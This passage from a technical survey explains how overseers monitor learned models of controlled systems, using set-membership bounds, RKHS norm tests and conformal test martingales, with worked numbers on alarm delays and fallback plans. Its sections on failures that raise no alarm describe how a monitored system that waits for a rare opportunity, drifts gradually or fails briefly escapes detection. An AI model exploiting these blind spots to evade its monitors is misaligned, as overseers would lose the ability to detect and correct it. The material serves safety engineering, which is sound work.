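A robot's choice of where to go can introduce a bias that the theorem rules out. Suppose the noise is +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability, and the robot returns to a place once more only if the noise on its first visit was −0.1. The average noise recorded there is +0.1 half the time, 0 a quarter of the time and −0.1 a quarter of the time. Its expected value is therefore +0.025, although the noise on each visit has an expected value of zero.

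Reed and colleagues also give a deterministic bound, which allows for the worst noise within the limit at every observation. It therefore holds for any inputs, but it is wider. With 100 equally weighted observations, weights summing to 1, and noise of up to 0.1, the allowance for noise is 0.1, compared with 0.027 for the probabilistic version at 95% confidence. Other worst-case bounds of this type, including the optimal bounds from Lahr and colleagues described earlier, also hold for any inputs. All of these bounds still require a limit on the RKHS norm that is correct wherever the system might go.

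### When the system can affect the noise

Both set-membership and kernel bounds assume that the next state depends only on the recorded state, the recorded action and the noise. The system can choose the state and action freely, but it can't have full control of the noise. Self-normalised bounds require the noise to average zero whatever happened before. Worst-case bounds allow any noise within the stated limit, even noise that the system chooses.

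These assumptions can fail without any hostile intent. For example, a software agent might start a large backup that fills the disk, causing a command to save a file to fail an hour later. If the overseer's record of the state doesn't include free disk space, the same recorded state and action now have a different result. The overseer would treat the difference as noise even though the agent caused it.

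Hidden internal state is harmless as long as it affects only which action the system chooses, because the overseer records the action. It becomes a problem when it affects the world in some other way. Suppose the running example has a hidden setting that adds either 0 or 0.3 to the next state. The model error is then no longer a function of x, so no slope or norm limit on such a function can be correct. If the overseer counts the setting as noise, the noise limit has to rise from 0.1 to 0.4. With the old limit, observations made under both settings would soon leave the feasible set empty. Observations made under only one setting would be consistent with each other and give a narrow bound that fails when the setting changes. A self-normalised kernel bound has the same weakness, because an offset that lasts for hundreds of steps does not average out.

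An overseer can add the missing quantity to the recorded state if it knows what is missing and can measure it. Otherwise, the noise limit has to cover every effect the system can have on the next state except through the recorded action. The overseer can't establish this limit statistically for a system that adapts, because the system's past behaviour may not include the largest effect it could have. Engineers can sometimes enforce a limit by design, for example with a motor too weak to move a load more than a known distance, or with permissions that let a program change things only through commands the overseer records.

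## Detecting during operation that an assumption has failed

An overseer who can't prove that a noise limit, a norm bound or exchangeability holds can still test that assumption against each new observation. A single observation can disprove the assumption, but the tests can never prove it, because the next observation may contradict it.

### An empty feasible set

In the example with one unknown number, the next state is θz plus noise of at most 0.1, and two observations left θ between 0.75 and 0.825. Suppose the next observation is z = 2, y = 1.9. Then 2θ must lie between 1.8 and 2.0, so θ must lie between 0.9 and 1.0. No value of θ fits all the observations, so the feasible set is empty. If the assumptions held, the set would contain the true model, so at least one of them is false.

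An earlier observation at the same input, z = 2, helps narrow down the cause. It gave 1.55, which differs from the new result by 0.35. If the noise never exceeded 0.1, two results at the same input could differ by at most 0.2. Replacing the straight line with a curve would therefore not help. Either the noise can exceed 0.1, or the next state depends on something besides z, such as time or an unrecorded setting.

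A non-empty set proves much less. *Control of nonlinear systems* (2014) calls assumptions "validated" when the set is non-empty, but explains that data can only invalidate them. The set can exclude the true model without being empty. Suppose z is always 1 and the noise is uniform between -0.2 and 0.2, but the overseer assumes its magnitude never exceeds 0.1. After three observations, the set excludes the true θ with probability 87.5% but is empty with probability only 50%, so in 37.5% of cases the overseer gets no alarm even though the true θ has been excluded. After ten observations, the set is empty 99% of the time.

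The same validation procedure can find the smallest slope limit K consistent with the data, and the paper suggests using a slightly larger value. In the running example, a residual of 0 at x = 1 and one of 0.5 at x = 2 rule out every K below 0.3. But K = 0.3 gives an error bound of 0.7 at x = 3, where the true error is 1.0.

Engineers can also test one particular model instead of waiting for the whole set to become empty. *Set-Membership Estimation for Fault Diagnosis of Nonlinear Systems* (Tsolakis, Ferranti and Reppa, 2024) gives each part of a vehicle a health value, which is 1 if the part works and lower if it is faulty. The method reports a fault when the data rule out 1, and it raises no false alarms if the noise limits are correct. It stores a simpler set that encloses the exact set of values consistent with the data. A looser enclosing set misses more faults, so users must trade computing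 time against sensitivity.

### A lower limit on the norm

For kernel bounds, the corresponding test computes the smallest RKHS norm of any function that fits the data. If this norm exceeds the assumed bound B, B is too small. The table shows the test applied to the running example with the exponential kernel and exact observations.

| Where the overseer has observed the error | Smallest norm that fits |
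|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 only | 0 |
| Also at x = 2 | 0.54 |
| Also at x = 3 | 1.03 |
| Also at x = 4 | 1.59 |
| True norm | 1.62 |

Without noise, one observation at x = 2 is enough to refute B = 0.5. But with noise of up to 0.1, residuals of 0 at x = 1 and 0.5 at x = 2 require a norm of only 0.40, so B = 0.5 is not refuted until the system reaches a state where the model's error is larger.

The smallest norm can only rise as data arrive, but it never gives an upper limit on the true norm. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) estimates an upper limit by also assuming that the function is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires. The method computes the smallest norm on increasingly dense grids and extrapolates its growth. It needs noise-free samples from the whole region, and sampling must be safe. This suits engineers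 approximating a controller they can evaluate anywhere, but an overseer can't safely sample the states it is trying to avoid.

A residual outside the band is also evidence against the assumptions, but how strong that evidence is depends on the kind of band. If the band is a worst-case bound and the overseer has added the full noise limit, one such residual proves that the norm bound, the kernel, the noise limit or the assumption of a fixed error function is wrong. If the band holds everywhere and at all times with probability 99%, the chance of ever seeing such a residual is at most 1% when the assumptions are correct. A 95% band for single inputs misses one case in twenty by design, so a single miss is weak evidence.

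A false band can also go undetected. With B = 0.5, the band at x = 2 is ±0.46, but the true error is 0.5. After allowing for noise, only a residual above about 0.56 would show that the band is wrong, and that happens less than one time in five.

### Betting against exchangeability

Conformal prediction assumes exchangeability. A conformal test martingale tests this assumption by betting against it. Each new score gets a p-value, which is the share of all scores so far that are larger, with ties broken at random. If the new score is the largest of 100, its p-value is a random number between 0 and 0.01. If the scores are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

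A bettor starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it at each step by a factor that depends on the p-value. For the bet to be fair, the factor must average 1 over evenly spread p-values. A simple choice is 1.5 − p, which increases the capital when p is small because the model's error is unusually large.

If the scores are exchangeable, the expected capital stays at 1. Suppose the bettor stops on reaching some level c. The expected capital is then at least c times the probability of getting there, so:

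> probability that the capital ever reaches c ≤ 1/c

Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939, implies that an alarm that sounds when the capital reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever sounding falsely, however long the overseer watches. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes the inequality as "quite tight" in practice.

Suppose the overseer of the small system has 99 calibration scores from states between 0 and 1. After four ordinary steps, the model error there jumps from 0 to 0.3, so every later score exceeds all the scores from before the jump. One possible run is:

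| Step | p-value | Factor | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 1.15 | 1.01 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 1.36 | 0.96 |
| 5 (error jumps) | 0.005 | 1.495 | 1.44 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 1.49 | 2.15 |
| 7 | 0.01 | 1.49 | 3.20 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 1.48 | 4.73 |
| 9 | 0.02 | 1.48 | 7.00 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 1.47 | 10.3 |
| 11 | 0.03 | 1.47 | 15.1 |
| 12 | 0.04 | 1.46 | 22.1 |

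The alarm sounds on the eighth step after the jump. The p-values rise gradually because each new score is also compared with the other recent ones.

### How long an alarm takes

Ville's inequality limits false alarms but not the delay before a true one. In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) trained models to predict the quality of white wines and then switched to red ones. An alarm sounded when the test's capital reached 100. For one type of model, the median delay was 70 wines when the score was the signed error and 222 when it was the absolute error. For another type, the absolute error gave a median of 720, and in at least a quarter of the simulations no alarm sounded within 1,000 red wines. In some runs the capital stopped growing because red wines were no longer unusual in the accumulated data.

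The alarm takes longer if the error jumps after a long quiet period. The bet is fair on average, but in a typical run the capital shrinks by about 4% per ordinary step. If the error had jumped after 1,000 ordinary steps instead of four, the alarm would have taken about 125 steps instead of eight. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, prove that the delay of such martingales can grow in proportion to the time before the change.

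Their remedy divides the starting capital among bettors who begin at different times, so that some of it has not yet been bet when the change comes. In a simulation with a late change, this detected the change about 350 times faster. The delay with this remedy is roughly (log T)/D, where T is the number of steps before the change and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old one. They also prove that, asymptotically and under suitable conditions, no detector with the same false-alarm guarantee can be faster.

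Under this formula, small changes take much longer to detect than large ones. For normally distributed scores with standard deviation 1, D is half the square of the shift in the mean. After 1,000 ordinary steps, the formula gives a delay of about 10 steps for a shift of 1.2 and about 1,400 steps for a shift of 0.1.

### Ignoring harmless changes

An ordinary martingale can raise an alarm when nothing is wrong. If a robot moves to an aisle where its model is more accurate, the scores are no longer exchangeable, and a martingale that also bets on large p-values will detect the change. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) avoids many such alarms by testing only whether outcomes for a given input have stayed the same. It calculates the p-values with likelihood-ratio weights, as in weighted conformal prediction, and estimates the weights during operation. A separate martingale monitors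 only the inputs. If both martingales raise an alarm, the inputs have probably shifted too far for weighting to help. If only the weighted one does, the outcomes for a given input have probably changed, as they would with worn tyres.

In a test on survey data about medical spending, a harmless shift began after 500 of 3,000 cases. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm, while the weighted one did not and kept coverage at its 90% target with narrower intervals. Other tests introduced changes that made the predictions worse, and compared the weighted martingale with a method that tracks the rate of misses directly, both with a false-alarm limit of 1%.

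| Average number of cases before the alarm | Weighted martingale | Tracking misses |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 |

The weights reduce false alarms, but weighted martingales were only about as fast as ordinary ones at raising an alarm when it was needed. A robot that acts 15 times a second gets through 116 cases in about eight seconds.

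The original theorem behind the weighted version was wrong, as Prinster and colleagues discovered when they used the AI model Claude Opus 5 to review their theory. Weighted p-values can each be uniformly distributed and still depend on one another, which makes the bets unfair. The corrected theorem requires that the next observation not depend on the order of the earlier ones, given their values. The experiments satisfy this condition, but a robot's successive states generally don't, because each state depends on the one before it.

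This kind of dependence can also invalidate an ordinary martingale's false-alarm guarantee. Han, Li and colleagues (2026) studied forecasts that look 96 steps ahead in *The Premise Is the Problem*. With a new forecast at every step, consecutive outcomes share 95 of their 96 values. In a simulation where nothing changed and the forecaster was exactly right, the martingale crossed its 5% threshold in 58 or 59 of 60 runs, compared with two or three when outcomes were independent. Scoring only every 96th forecast restored the guarantee for this ideal forecaster. An overseer who checks 50-step predictions could score every 50th one, but evidence would accumulate far more slowly.

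Updating the model can hide a change from a detector that monitors its errors. Han and colleagues introduced a lasting change into 45 runs. A detector monitoring the errors of the original, frozen model raised an alarm within 960 steps in 28 runs, while one monitoring the errors of a continually corrected model raised none. An overseer who keeps updating a world model should therefore also monitor a frozen copy. Even the frozen-model detector had no valid false-alarm guarantee, however, because the errors were not independent.

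### Failures that raise no alarm

These tests cannot detect failures in places the system hasn't been. In the running example, data from between 0 and 1 never empty the feasible set for K = 0.2, never push the smallest norm above zero when the observations are exact, and produce perfectly even p-values, but these results give no information about x = 3. In the simulations where a common band often failed, Fiedler and colleagues had taken all the observations between 0 and 1 but checked the band from −2 to 2, so a failure outside the range of the data would not show up in the residuals.

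Brief failures can also pass unnoticed. With the factor 1.5 − p, the capital can grow by at most half at each step, so a bettor who starts at 1 needs at least eight bad steps to reach 20. If a robot passes a forklift in three steps, the capital rises only during those steps and then falls again. A bolder bet, such as the factor 0.15 × p^(−0.85) that Bhattacharyya and Ramdas use in a simulation, multiplies the capital by about 14 when p is 0.005. But it loses 73% of the capital at an ordinary step with p = 0.5, so the gains from isolated failures still don't accumulate.

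A monitored system may behave differently after calibration. If its new behaviour causes larger errors at every step, a martingale will eventually detect the change. If the system behaves as before until a rare opportunity arises, the change can't be detected until then, and an ordinary martingale will have lost most of its capital in the meantime. A system that changes gradually can also shift what counts as normal, because its recent scores are added to those that new scores are compared with. Ville's inequality doesn't help here because it does not bound the probability of a missed alarm.

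Some harms are done as soon as the first violation occurs, so detecting it is too late to prevent them. If the system starts at x = 3, the first residual shows that K = 0.2 is wrong, but by then the system has already exceeded its limit of 3.2.

In the earlier noise-free run from x = 2, the state passes through 2.10, 2.23, 2.40, 2.62 and 2.90, then reaches 3.28 and crosses the limit on the sixth step. The first residual is 0.5, which refutes K = 0.2 five steps before the crossing. A martingale that starts with a capital of 1 has reached only about 11 by the time of the crossing.

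### After the alarm

An overseer can respond to an alarm by switching to a known safe action, widening the error set or stopping the system. Each response depends on assumptions of its own, and the alarm may have just shown that one of them is false.

Suppose the small system has a brake that lowers the next state by 0.2. The world model predicts that braking at 2.90 brings the state down to 2.12, but the state actually rises to 3.07 and then to 3.29, over the limit. The brake works only from states below about 2.33, so the overseer has to apply it within two steps of starting at x = 2. The set-membership alarm comes early enough for this, unlike the martingale's alarm.

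*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) makes such requirements explicit for systems whose perception may fail. The controller always keeps a precomputed fallback plan. After an alarm, it follows this plan until the system reaches a recovery set, a group of states from which a known policy can keep the system safe. The guarantee holds only if such a set exists, the recovery policy uses only measurements that remain reliable, and the monitor hasn't missed an earlier fault. If the alarm shows that the world model itself is wrong, a fallback plan computed with that model is no longer trustworthy, so the overseer needs other evidence that the fallback is safe.

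Past experience with a safe policy is one such source, and Prinster and colleagues rely on it in conformal policy control. But if the alarm means the environment has changed, the policy's good record may no longer apply.

How the overseer should widen the set depends on which assumption failed. After the contradictory observation at z = 2, the overseer might raise the noise limit from 0.1 to 0.2. All three observations then fit only if θ is between 0.85 and 0.875. This set is narrower than the one before the contradiction, although the overseer has just learned that an assumption was wrong. If the real cause was a sudden change in θ, the overseer should instead discard the old observations and keep the noise limit, which gives a range from 0.9 to 1.0. The two ranges don't overlap, and three observations aren't enough to choose between them. Until more data arrive, the cautious choice is a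 set that contains both.

An automatic response to a fault can do more damage than the fault itself. Han and colleagues tested a forecaster with several protective changes, one of which reset its uncertainty estimates after each alarm. In 450 runs, most of them with deliberately corrupted feedback, its errors grew out of control 60 times. With only the reset removed, this happened once. The difference appeared when feedback arrived immediately. With realistic delays, such failures were rare with or without the reset.

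Stopping requires no prediction from the world model, but it assumes that standing still is safe. That is usually true for a warehouse robot in an empty aisle, but false for an arm holding a pan of wax over a hotplate or a software agent halfway through moving a database.
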